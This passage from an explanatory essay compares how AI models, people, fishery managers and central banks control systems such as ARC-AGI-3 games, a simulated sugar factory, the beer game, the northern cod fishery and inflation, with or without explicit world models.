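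Vafa and colleagues applied it to games, logic puzzles and navigation. In all three, the networks did well on existing tests but had much less coherent models than those tests suggested. A network trained on taxi journeys in New York gave almost perfect directions, but flaws in its model meant that it could complete only about two thirds of journeys when detours affected about 1% of the turns. A network trained on random walks through the same streets coped better, probably because it had seen many turns that no efficient driver would make.

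A network can therefore predict well along familiar routes without having a map that works for other routes. A controller trained on a narrow set of records has the same weakness. Bush and colleagues did not run a coherence test of this kind, so their agent's knowledge of Sokoban could have similar gaps. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the taxi network learned to imitate journeys, while the Sokoban agent received rewards for solving whole puzzles, which penalises at least the gaps that make it fail.

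### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

Researchers can also test general-purpose AI models on systems the models have never encountered. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to act to discover what the controls do, how objects behave and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player uses compared with people. The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026.

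Solving some levels doesn't require understanding the rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* lists a 2025 winner, StochasticGoose, that completed 18 levels of an early version of the benchmark. It relied largely on brute force, trying actions likely to change the picture, and failed once the organisers began to score efficiency. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes another program that beat the language models of the time by systematically recording the states it had visited. Such a record is a small world model, but like the nearest-neighbour controller's list, it covers only what the program has already tried.

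Scores then rose quickly, partly because of better memory. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that in one game, GPT-5.6 Sol went from solving at most one level to solving all six when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) combined a memory with instructions to maintain a model of each game as runnable code. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on 25 public games with this setup and 13.3% without it. Memory alone had a large effect in OpenAI's test, so the coded model can't account for the whole difference.

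OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in November, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). With a setup that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, the two models scored 99.9% and 100%.

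The records of GPT-6 Astra's play show that it formed models of the games, which a score alone can't show. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes notes in which it listed objects, rules and planned sequences of actions, using a compact shorthand that it invented for each game. When it could also run code, it wrote programs to simulate the games. For a maze with moving guards, it wrote one program to predict the patrols and another to check the predictions against what it saw. These are explicit models that no designer supplied. With its hidden reasoning preserved, it also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, which is hard to explain by blind search. GPT-6.2 Astra presumably works in much the same way, but its score doesn't establish that.

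The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of language models, accepts that GPT-6 Astra builds symbolic world models, but argues in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the key question is how robust this ability is. ARC Prize also cautions that the games have fixed rules, no randomness and clear goals. A few lines of code can describe a maze with guards exactly, but no short program can do that for a turbulent flow or a fish stock. The result shows that a capable agent will build an explicit model when the system has simple rules and it has reason to limit its trials, but not what the agent would do where no such rules are available.

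### Practising with a humanoid robot

Physical tasks are closer to the control problems in flows and plasmas, because objects slip, bend and spill. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put language models in control of a simulated robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. It kept only the notes and code it had written during practice.

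GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a moving cart. These three tasks and walking the robot to a goal, which every model could do, account for 40 of its 61 successes. All the models did badly at loading a dishwasher, together putting five dishes in the rack over 90 episodes, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

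These results don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra formed a model of the robot. Its files might have contained predictions of how the arm moves under each command, or just a procedure that had worked in practice, which it corrected using the camera. It also started with a lot of general knowledge about robots and household objects. The failure with laundry could mean the models lacked good predictions of how cloth behaves, but clumsy hands or poor vision could explain it equally well.

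Success also depends on what the language model has to control. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move. The language model may then need to predict only that the command "walk to the table" will get the robot there, while the controller handles balance. A direct test of whether the AI has built a model would be to have it predict where an object will end up before each action, then change the object's weight or the robot's grip and see whether the predictions adjust.

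## Laboratory studies of people controlling systems they cannot describe

Researchers can ask a person how a system works, which they can't do with a network trained to shape a plasma. In *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, Berry and Broadbent (1984) found that practice on simulated systems made people better at controlling them but no better at answering questions about them.

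### The sugar factory

In the best-known task, participants ran a sugar factory. In each round they chose a workforce of between 100 and 1,200, in steps of 100, and then saw how much sugar the factory had made. The goal was to keep output at 9,000 tons. Nobody told them the rule, which was

P(t) = 2·W(t) − P(t−1),

where W is the workforce in hundreds and P the output in thousands of tons. The program kept P between 1 and 12, and in about two thirds of rounds it also moved the output up or down by one step at random.

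The minus sign makes the factory confusing. Without the random steps, 900 workers will produce 12,000 tons if the last output was 6,000. The same workforce will then produce 6,000 tons, then 12,000 again. To reach the target of 9,000 tons, the player has to set the workforce, in hundreds, about halfway between nine and the last output in thousands of tons. After an output of 6,000 tons, that means 700 or 800 workers.

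An output within 1,000 tons of the target counted as a success. A player who knew the equation would average about 25 successes in 30 rounds, and one choosing at random about four. *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) reports a replication in which 38 students averaged 7.6 successes in their first 30 rounds and 9.1 in the next 30, an increase that could be due to chance. In a second experiment, 81 students clearly improved with practice, but people with these scores have still only partly learned the task.

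In written questions, Berry and Broadbent gave participants the current output and a new workforce, and asked for the next output. A world model, as Richens and colleagues define it, consists of this kind of information. Practice improved participants' control of the system but not their answers, and explaining the system to them did the reverse. The explanation improved control only when participants also had to talk through their decisions as they made them. So people could acquire a model that they could report and still fail to use it to control the system.

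### What the questions missed

Berry and Broadbent also found that people who controlled the factory better tended to do worse on questions about it. Some psychologists took this as a sign of two competing kinds of learning, one conscious and one unconscious. Buchner and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation: people who keep the output near the target see few of the factory's 144 combinations of output and workforce, while the questions cover the full range.

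Their first experiment supported this. In the second block, students with more successes had seen fewer different combinations (a correlation of −0.40), and students who had seen more combinations answered more questions correctly (0.37). Students were right on 56% of the questions about combinations they had seen and 39% of the others. They averaged five correct answers out of 12, when about three would be expected from guessing, so they had some knowledge to report.

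But limited experience can't be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, students given a new target in each block met more combinations than those with a fixed target (39.5 compared with 31.1) but answered fewer of the 24 questions correctly (8.2 compared with 9.7).

People may instead store instances that worked, such as "at 6,000 tons, 700 workers was right", and repeat them. Dienes and Fahey tested this in *The role of specific instances in controlling a dynamic system* (1995) and found that people did better in situations they had already handled correctly. A list of such instances is a policy, and it doesn't show what hiring 1,000 workers would have done. Xie and Guo's nearest-neighbour controller, by contrast, stores how the system responded.

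These experiments show that people can control a system without being able to report a model of it, but not that they have no model. Dienes and Berry (1997), reviewing this research, treat the sense in which such knowledge is implicit as an open question, and people may hold it in a form that a written test doesn't measure. The theorems about general agents suggest a better method, which is to offer people bets on the next output and infer their probabilities from their choices. Even if people had no model at all, that would prove little about harder systems, because 144 combinations are few enough to learn one at a time.

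### Catching a ball

A fielder can follow a rule to reach the landing place of a high ball before the ball does, without forecasting where it will land. The rule uses the tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball, which is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder.

Suppose that a ball stays in the air for four seconds and lands 60 metres away. Ignoring air resistance and the height of the fielder's eyes, the tangent for a fielder who stands still is:

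| Fielder's distance from the batter | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | 0.43 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 60 metres | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 70 metres | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Seville Chapman pointed out in 1968 that if a fielder is standing where the ball will land, the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation rises at a steady rate. The rise speeds up if the fielder is too close to the batter and slows down if the fielder is too far away. The fielder can therefore run backwards when the rise is speeding up and forwards when it is slowing down.

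Air resistance keeps a real ball from following Chapman's perfect curve, but the rule still works for a running fielder. If the fielder keeps the tangent rising steadily, it is still above zero when the ball comes down to eye level. The ball's height above the eyes is then zero, so the tangent can be above zero only if the distance is also zero, meaning the ball has reached the fielder. Like the proof about integral action, this argument needs no equation for the system, though it assumes the fielder can run fast enough.

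McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, filmed skilled fielders running to catch balls from a machine 45 metres away. The fielders ran at speeds that kept the tangent of their angle of gaze to the ball rising steadily. They ran through the landing place just as the ball arrived, although they could have run there and waited if they had worked out where it was.

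Films alone can't rule out a hidden calculation that produces the same path. Brown University (2010) described a stricter test by Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren, who had players chase simulated balls in virtual reality, where a ball can depart from its natural path in mid-flight. The players' movements fitted the steady-rise rule better than a mental model of the trajectory, and their mistakes also fitted the rule. *Paradoxical popups* (2008) analyses very high balls whose spin makes them loop near the top. Infielders sometimes run back and forth under such balls, and the paper attributes this to the same rule, which is normally reliable but here sends them the wrong way at first.

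Fielders can use the rule only while they can see the ball. The first recordings of players' eye movements as they ran at full speed for fly balls, reported by Inside Science, showed that they kept watching the ball. When people can't do this, or have too little time to react, they seem to predict where the ball will go. Michael Land and Peter McLeod found in 2000 that cricket batsmen look at the place where the ball will bounce before it gets there. Boris Belousov and colleagues showed in 2016 that a single optimal controller can produce both kinds of behaviour, tracking the ball when it is visible and the controller can react quickly, and predicting otherwise. So the evidence from fielders shows that people do without a forecast when feedback is good enough, though they may still be able to make one.

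### The beer game

Delay makes feedback much less useful. Sterman (1989), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, studied this with the beer game, a board game from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week each player ships beer to the customer below and orders more from the supplier above, except the factory, which orders its own production. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed costs $1.00 a week. Orders take at least four weeks to arrive, or three at the factory. Players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what consumers order. Consumers order four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

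Sterman analysed 11 supply-chain games with 44 players, including students and senior executives. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used the same limited information. Customers' orders rose only once, by four cases a week, but factories' orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. Stocks ran out all along the chain and then piled up.

Most players' orders closely followed the formula

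order = expected demand + α·(target − stock − β·supply line),

where the *supply line* is the beer a player has ordered but not yet received. The costs were lowest with α and β both equal to 1. The players' average β was 0.34, so they took account of only about a third of the beer on its way to them. One factory player ignored it entirely and ordered about two thirds of the shortfall every week. Nothing arrived for three weeks, so by the time of the first delivery this player had ordered twice what was missing. Sterman compares this to a diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes, because the first one hasn't come yet. The same approach works well for hammering a nail, where each blow has its effect at once.

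When a player ignores the supply line, a longer delay reduces the share of the shortfall they can order each week without causing swings in stock that keep growing. A short calculation, assuming constant demand and a supplier that never runs out, puts this limit at 200% for a one-week delay, 100% for two weeks, 62% for three and 45% for four. The factory player was ordering 65% with a three-week delay, just above the limit. For a player who counts the whole supply line, the limit stays at 200% however long the delay.

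Most players wrongly blamed the customers, and when Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand, they typically drew a large rise followed by a fall. Many thought they needed better forecasts, but Sterman notes that even a perfect forecast would not stop a player who ignores the supply line from ordering too much. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested this by giving every player the probabilities of customer demand, and the swings still grew from one firm to the next. The players needed only a very small model, one that predicts that beer already ordered will arrive.

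Letting players see each other's stocks helps less reliably than it first appeared to. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports data from a 2023 replication by Davis and colleagues at two American universities. At one, the typical variance of orders fell from 31 to 20 when players had this information. At the other, it fell from 20 to 18, which could be due to chance.

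### Language models in the same game

The training data of language models presumably includes many explanations of the beer game, so the models may be able to describe the system and still control it badly. Jiang and colleagues had DeepSeek and GPT models play all four roles, with instructions that included the probabilities of demand. The variance of orders still grew by 74–82% along the chain, even for models trained to reason at length.

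*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with more than 100 students. Without special preparation, teams of GPT-5 mini had costs 33% below the students', and teams of Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, had costs 77% below. But the results were erratic. Over 30 runs, GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927 and reached 8,644 in the worst run. When Qwen-3 4B decided each order by a majority vote of 100 answers, its orders varied about as much as before. Long and colleagues concluded that the problem was a poor policy rather than random variation in the answers, and they mention neglect of the supply line as one of the policy's errors. Further training with reinforcement learning on the costs of the whole chain made the orders much steadier.

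Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, measured this neglect in four recent models. Each agent received its supply line as a number every day. The table compares the models with a standard rule that counts the whole supply line, and the costs are for normal weather.

| Model | Cost above the standard rule | Share of supply line counted |
|---|---|---|
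| GPT-6.1 Terra | 4% | 69–90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 16% | 47–80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 52–84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77% | 27% or less |

Three of the four counted more than the 34% that Sterman measured in people. A rule imitating Sterman's players cost more than twice as much as the standard rule, but Sterman had estimated that rule from a game with different demand.

Joo and colleagues then warned the agents that a typhoon might close the port supplying the chain. The best simple rule did slightly better by ordering a little extra at the importer, the firm directly behind the port. Although the probabilities in the warnings were accurate, the warnings raised average costs in all four language-model chains, and the increase was clear for the two Claude models. In three of the chains, firms stocked up even when the port didn't supply them directly. The models ran at a low reasoning setting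 and might do better with more time to think, and the test covered only ten sequences of demand. Nobody appears to have published a similar test with the sugar factory.

### Simulated towns

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner gave people much larger systems to run. His book *Die Logik des Misslingens* ("The Logic of Failure") describes Tanaland, an imaginary region of East Africa, and Lohhausen, a small town with more than 2,000 variables. In Tanaland, participants typically improved medical care and the food supply. These measures worked as intended, and for a while life got better, but they had a side effect that took years to appear. The population grew faster than the harvests, and famine followed.

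In Lohhausen, 48 participants each served as mayor for ten simulated years. Many did badly, but some ran the town well, and intelligence test scores poorly predicted which. Dörner found that the successful mayors asked more often why things happened and tested their assumptions, while the others tended to jump from one problem to the next. This suggests that an explicit model helps people control such a system, although the successful mayors may have differed in other ways.

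The towns and the sugar factory differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference matters most, but smaller experiments separate the causes better. Ute Reichert and Dörner had people control the temperature of a simulated cold store with a single dial. Participants had only one variable to watch, but it responded late, and many kept overcorrecting. Ernst Diehl and Sterman varied both the delay and the strength of side effects in a stock-keeping task, and found in 1995 that performance fell sharply as either increased. People can therefore fail to control even a simple system if it responds with a delay. The effect of the number of variables is harder to isolate, because adding linked variables usually adds side effects.

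Delay also reduces how much people can learn from practice. A sugar-factory player sees the results of 60 decisions in one session, while a mayor whose policies take five years to show effects sees the results of very few in a ten-year term. Real fisheries and economies have similar delays, and nobody can restart them.

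## How people manage fisheries, ecosystems and economies

It is hard to judge how well people manage a fishery or an economy because nobody observes what would have happened under a different policy. The judgment also depends on what they were trying to achieve. Keeping one variable within bounds, such as a fish stock above a danger level or inflation near 2%, usually takes much less knowledge than moving a whole system to a chosen state.

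### Catch rules that follow a survey

Fishery scientists often base quotas on a stock assessment, which is a population model fitted to past catches and surveys. A simpler kind of rule uses only a survey index, such as the weight of fish that a research ship catches per hour of trawling. Fischer, De Oliveira and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring a relative harvest rate strategy for moderately data-limited fisheries management*, studied the rule

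next year's catch = I · H · b.

I is the latest index, and H is a target ratio of catch to index. The safeguard b is normally 1, but it falls in proportion to the index when the index drops below a trigger value, usually 1.4 times the lowest index on record.

Suppose boats caught 10,000 tonnes a year when the index was 50, so H is 200. Suppose also that the lowest index on record is 25, so the trigger is 35. If the index falls to 40, the rule allows 8,000 tonnes. If it falls to 28, b is 0.8 and the rule allows 4,480 tonnes.

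To choose H, scientists look for past years in which the fish caught were long on average, a sign that fishing was light enough for many to grow old. The rule doesn't require a forecast or an estimate of the stock's size. If the survey always misses half the fish, the index is half as large and H is twice as large, so the quota stays the same. But if the survey starts to miss more fish, the quota will be too low.

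### Testing rules on simulated stocks

Scientists test such rules by *management strategy evaluation*. A program simulates a fish population, a survey that measures it with error, the quota and the catch, year after year. Fischer and colleagues simulated 29 stocks with three fishing histories, typically running each case 500 times over 50 simulated years. They wanted large, steady catches and no more than a 5% risk that the stock would fall below a danger level.

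After tuning, mostly by multiplying H by a constant, the rule did better than one that adjusts the previous year's catch. But the right ratio varied greatly between species. In tests of the ratio alone, the long-run catch of a slow-growing anglerfish was near its maximum only with ratios below 0.15, while whiting did well anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. For sandeel, the fastest-growing species, no ratio gave even 30% of the maximum. Setting the ratio too high quickly led to overfishing. With the default settings, a depleted pollack stock stayed depleted, which suggests that a rule that keeps a stock stable may not rebuild it.

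Simple rules can also compete with more elaborate methods. *Performance review of simple management procedures* found in simulations that some outperformed assessments based on long records of catch and fishing effort, though biased catch data harmed them most. Fischer and colleagues call their type of rule model-free, but it is tuned in simulators, like the networks that control plasma shape.

### The collapse of northern cod

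The cod off Newfoundland and Labrador once supported one of the world's largest fisheries. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968. After Canada took control of most of these waters in 1977, managers aimed to take about a fifth of the fishable stock each year and relied on a population model to work out the tonnage.

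The model overestimated the stock, so boats caught far more than a fifth of it. Scientists revised their estimates in early 1989, and the original target then implied a quota of about 125,000 tonnes. The government set the quota at 235,000, only slightly below the previous year's 266,000. It closed the fishery in 1992. *In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026) puts the resulting job losses at around 30,000, the largest layoff in Canadian history.

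A common explanation for the error is that scientists relied too much on commercial catch rates. If a stock shrinks by half but gathers in shoals as dense as before, a trawler that can find the shoals still catches as much per hour. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* re-examines this explanation and cautions that researchers have not checked every supposed lesson of the collapse against the data. Politics also played a part, and *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* documents non-scientific influences on how the fisheries department released information about cod.

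The ocean changed as well. The water became unusually cold, and capelin, the cod's main prey, collapsed in 1991. The current assessment estimates that natural mortality among cod aged five and over rose from below 0.4 to about 2.5 in 1992–94. Without fishing, about 67% of the fish would survive a year at a rate of 0.4, and 8% at 2.5. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, found no drop in the number of young cod joining six Canadian stocks that would explain their collapse, and calculated that they would almost certainly have detected an overall fall of 20%. This suggests the stocks collapsed because more fish died, rather than because fewer young fish joined them, but it doesn't show how many deaths were due to fishing and how many to cold or hunger.

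*High cod catches could have been sustained in Eastern Canada for decades* (2021) uses a simple model, fitted to more than 500 years of catches, to estimate that the cod stock could have supplied about 200,000 tonnes a year if it had been allowed to rebuild in the 1980s. That figure is uncertain because it depends on how well a larger stock would have survived the early 1990s. The collapse shows the danger of setting a quota as if the estimated stock size were exact. It doesn't show that a survey rule would have done better than a population model, because a rule with too high a target would have failed in the same way.

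Similar errors occurred later in New England. Wiedenmann and Jensen (2018), in *Uncertainty in stock assessment estimates for New England groundfish*, found that since 2004 catches had averaged 29% below their targets, but harvest rates had averaged 151% above theirs. Boats caught less than managers allowed but a much larger share of the fish than managers intended, mainly because the assessments overestimated abundance. If one stock had exactly these figures, and its harvest rate were catch divided by stock size, its true size would have been about 28% of the estimate.

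### What closing the fishery achieved

Fishers expected the closure to last a few years, but it lasted 32. Fishing has killed less than 5% of the older cod each year since 2004, yet the breeding stock barely grew between 2016 and 2024. It then rose to an estimated 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026. The Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) announced a quota increase from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes.

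The department now classifies the stock as healthy, but it has lowered its benchmarks. Oceana Canada's *Moving the benchmark won't rebuild northern cod* argues that the stock would still be critical under the old limit of around 790,000 tonnes. The department acknowledges in its assessment that the stock's apparent status has tended to improve more than its weight alone would justify.

The forecasts remain very uncertain. If catches stay at the 2025 level, the department projects with 95% confidence that the stock in 2029 will be between 0.98 and 6.25 times the new critical limit. But a cautious quota can work without a precise forecast. A fisheries scientist quoted by Forward says that boats now take 5–7% of the stock a year, well below the usual sustainable standard of about 20%. Managers can keep fishing from making the stock worse, but they cannot steer it back to its 1960s abundance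 because they do not control water temperature or the supply of capelin.

### Stocks under intensive management

Many other stocks have done better. *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn, Amoroso and colleagues, 2020) compiled trends for scientifically assessed stocks, which supply half the reported world catch. On average, their abundance was rising and had reached proposed target levels. Regions with less-developed management had three times the harvest rate and half the abundance, according to the study's abstract on the research website TABLE.

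If four fish stocks are at half their targets and a fifth is at three times its target, the average is exactly on target even though four of the five are well below theirs. Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021), in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, argue that claims of recovery depend on how one averages such different stocks.

Newer figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) also show large regional differences. Its 2025 review rated 92.7% of stocks in the Northeast Pacific and 85% in the Southwest Pacific as sustainable, according to the fishery certifier MSC (2025). The journalist Sharon Atieno reported that fishers were harvesting 65% of stocks in the Mediterranean and Black Sea unsustainably. The worldwide share of sustainable stocks fell from 64.5% to 62.4% in the 2026 review. MSC's *Five takeaways from the FAO SOFIA report 2026* (2026) attributes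 part of the fall to the FAO's method, and the review covers more stocks than before (MSC, 2026).

These comparisons favour intensive management, but they don't isolate its effect. Countries that can afford surveys can also afford patrols, payments to fishers who stay ashore, and imported fish. Most of the well-managed stocks also have population models, so their recovery is hardly evidence that stocks can be managed without one. But the central prediction is very simple: a stock will usually grow if people catch much less of it.

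Some managers don't use quotas. In 1996 the anthropologist James Acheson and the economist James Wilson argued that fish populations may be chaotic, so managers should control how people fish instead of forecasting how much they can catch. Maine's lobster fishery works this way, with no overall quota. Fishers must return small lobsters, very large ones and egg-bearing females. Landings rose from about 20 million pounds a year in the 1980s to more than 130 million in 2016, then fell below 90 million in 2024. The rules protect breeding lobsters without anyone counting them, but warmer water and the loss of cod, which eat young lobsters, probably also contributed to the increase.

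### Policies as experiments

In *adaptive management*, which the ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed in the 1970s and 1980s, managers treat policies as experiments. They write down rival explanations of how an ecosystem works, choose actions whose results should differ depending on which explanation is right, and monitor what happens. As in adaptive control, the learning happens while the system runs, but in active adaptive management, managers also disturb the system on purpose.

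On Australia's North West Shelf, valuable fish had declined as trawling increased. The trawlers might have caught too many of them, or the nets might have destroyed the sponges and corals where the fish lived. In the 1980s, managers closed some areas to trawling and left another open. Keith Sainsbury and colleagues found that the valuable fish and the larger seabed animals increased in a closed area but continued to decline in the open one, which supported the habitat explanation. This design gives better evidence than most fishery records because it compares areas managed differently over the same years.

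Since 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service has used a more passive version to set hunting rules for mallard ducks. It began with four equally weighted population models and changes the weights each year according to how well each model predicted the duck count. Suppose two equally weighted models predict 8 million and 9 million ducks, and the count is 8.2 million, with a typical error of half a million. That count is 3.3 times as likely under the first model, so its weight rises from 50% to 77%. The hunting rules can therefore improve without anyone first deciding which model is right.

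Adaptive management is rarely carried out in full. In 1997 Walters reviewed 25 plans for adaptive management of rivers and coasts. Only seven had led to large experiments, and only two of those had a good statistical design. Martin Westgate and colleagues searched the literature in 2013 and found 54 projects that claimed to practise adaptive management, of which 13 met the definition and had published monitoring data. Experiments cost money, and the people who bear the losses may not benefit from what is learned. Natural variation can also hide the effect of a policy for years.

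### Approximate control of a complex fishery

Managers who do use a model must choose how detailed to make it. They can find the best policy for a very simple model, but usually only a good approximation for a realistic one. *Pretty darn good control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) compared a policy trained by model-free reinforcement learning with two traditional rules.

Under *constant escapement*, boats leave a fixed number of fish in the sea and catch the rest. If that threshold is 0.5 and the stock is 0.7, they catch 0.2. If the stock is 0.45, they catch nothing. This rule is optimal in the standard single-species model. Under *constant mortality*, boats catch the same fraction of the stock every year.

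Montealegre-Mora and colleagues tested the policies in four simulated fisheries, with 100 runs of up to 200 years each. The reward was the total catch, with a penalty if any species fell below 0.05, which was 5–10% of its natural level.

| Simulated fishery | Result |
|---|---|
| One species | The learned policy matched constant escapement, and constant mortality did much worse |
| Three species, one fished | All three did about equally well |
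| Three species, two fished | The learned policy did best, and constant mortality beat constant escapement |
| The same, with one species' growth rate halving over 100 years | The learned policy did best, and constant mortality beat constant escapement |

The third species in the larger models was a predator that ate the other two. Most early failures occurred when it nearly died out for lack of prey. The learned policy reduced fishing when the predator became scarce, whereas a fixed threshold for each fished species couldn't respond to the predator's decline. Constant mortality could also avoid most crashes, but only with lower fishing rates that considerably reduced the total reward.

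The learned policy took at most about an hour to train on two graphics processors. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues trained it entirely in the same simulators they used to tune the traditional rules, for which they tried 2,601 settings in the two-fishery cases. So the experiment mainly shows the value of letting a policy respond to all three species. It doesn't compare the best policy for a simple model with one learned in a complex model, which would probably have favoured the learned policy more.

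The learned policy still outperformed constant escapement when Montealegre-Mora and colleagues varied the parameters by up to about 20%. But they retrained the policy for each variation, so they tested whether the method works in many fisheries and did not test whether an already trained policy still works when its model is wrong. The simulated managers also had exact counts of every species and boats that caught exactly what they were told to, and managers of northern cod never had either.

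### A formula for interest rates

A central bank's main actuator is a short-term interest rate. Higher rates discourage borrowing and spending, which lowers inflation after a delay. In 1993 the economist John Taylor published a formula that closely matched recent decisions by the US central bank, the Federal Reserve:

i = 2 + π + 0.5·(π − 2) + 0.5·y.

Here i is the interest rate, π is inflation over the past year, and y is the *output gap*, the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its sustainable level. The first 2 is the assumed neutral real interest rate, and the 2 in brackets is the inflation target. If inflation is 4% and output is 1% above its sustainable level, the rate is 2 + 4 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.5%. If inflation is on target and there is no output gap, the rate is 4%.

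The rule raises the interest rate by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation. Borrowers respond to the real rate, which is roughly the interest rate minus inflation. If the central bank raised its rate by only 0.8 points for each extra point of inflation, the real rate would fall by 0.2 points and borrowing would become more attractive when inflation was too high.

This is proportional feedback without a forecast, but it relies on the output gap, which nobody can observe. The economist Athanasios Orphanides showed that American officials in the 1970s greatly overestimated how far the economy was below its potential. Underestimating y by five points makes the prescribed rate 2.5 points too low. Orphanides concluded that following the rule with the data available at the time would not have prevented the decade's inflation. The managers of northern cod made a similar mistake when they acted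 on a poor estimate of something they couldn't see.

### Rules in rival models

Economists disagree about which model of the economy is right, so they test interest-rate rules in several models, much as fishery scientists test catch rules on many simulated stocks. In 1999 Andrew Levin, Volker Wieland and John Williams compared rules in four models of the American economy. Complicated rules did only slightly better than simple ones in the model they were tuned for, and were less reliable in the others.

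A toy economy shows how badly a rule can transfer. Suppose that each point of the real interest rate above its neutral level lowers inflation by 0.2 points in the next quarter, and that people never look ahead. If inflation is one point above target, Taylor's rule, without its response to output, raises the real rate by half a point, and the excess inflation shrinks by a tenth each quarter. Another rule sets the interest rate to last quarter's rate plus half the current excess inflation. It keeps raising the rate until inflation is back on target, by which time the rate is far too high. Inflation then swings below the target and back above it, and the swings grow about sevenfold with each cycle.

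Rules of this second kind often work well in models where people look ahead, because people expect rates to keep rising until inflation falls and so cut their spending early. Levin and Williams found in 2003 that rules tuned to such models could make a backward-looking economy unstable. A compromise rule that did reasonably well in all their models existed only if the central bank gave substantial weight to stabilising both inflation and output. So testing a rule in rival models can protect against some errors, but only if one of the models is close enough to reality.

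### When people respond to the policy

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relation between economic variables may break down when a government tries to exploit it, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. Suppose that

inflation = expected inflation + 0.5·(5 − unemployment),

with inflation and unemployment in percent. While people expect 2% inflation, the records show 3% inflation whenever unemployment is 3%. A government might decide that this is a price worth paying and hold unemployment at 3%. Once people expect 3% inflation, the actual rate becomes 4%, then 5%. The records were accurate, but they could not predict the effect of the new policy.

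This problem is different from chaos, because air responds to pressure in the same way whether or not a meteorologist has published a plan. Lucas proposed to solve it by modelling people's aims and expectations, so his argument is a reason to build a deeper model rather than to give up on modelling.

How much this matters depends on the size of the policy change. Glenn Rudebusch of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found in 2005 that past shifts in American monetary policy would have altered simple statistical relations too little for economists to detect easily. With a stable, public rule, the effect may also help the central bank, because people who expect the bank to bring inflation down will raise prices and wages by less.

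### The record on inflation

New Zealand introduced formal inflation targets in 1990, and many countries followed. Inflation in most rich countries then stayed low for about three decades. In the euro area, it averaged about 1.7% a year over the currency's first two decades, against a goal of just under 2%.

It is less clear how much the targets contributed. Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared seven rich countries that adopted targets in the early 1990s with 13 that didn't. Inflation fell more in the countries with targets, but it had started higher there. Once they allowed for this, they found no clear benefit from the targets. Central banks without formal targets were also trying to keep inflation low, though, so the study doesn't show that monetary policy had no effect.

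The bounds failed in 2021–23. Consumer price inflation peaked at 9.1% in the United States, 10.6% in the euro area and 11.1% in the United Kingdom. In December 2021, the median Federal Reserve policymaker predicted 2.6% inflation for 2022 on the bank's preferred measure, and an interest rate of 0.9% at the end of the year. Inflation was nearly 6%, and the rate ended the year above 4%.

The Federal Reserve kept its rate near zero until March 2022 because officials expected inflation to fade. With inflation at 6% and no output gap, Taylor's formula gives an interest rate of 10%. A simple feedback rule like this would therefore have raised rates much earlier, but such a steep increase might have caused a deep recession.

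By July 2023 the Federal Reserve had raised its interest rate above 5%. American consumer price inflation fell to 3.4% by December, with unemployment still below 4%. But supply chains recovered and energy prices fell over the same period. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard estimated in 2023 that shortages and jumps in food and energy prices had caused most of the initial surge. So some of the fall would have happened without the rate rises, though confidence that the Federal Reserve would act may have kept the surge from lasting longer.

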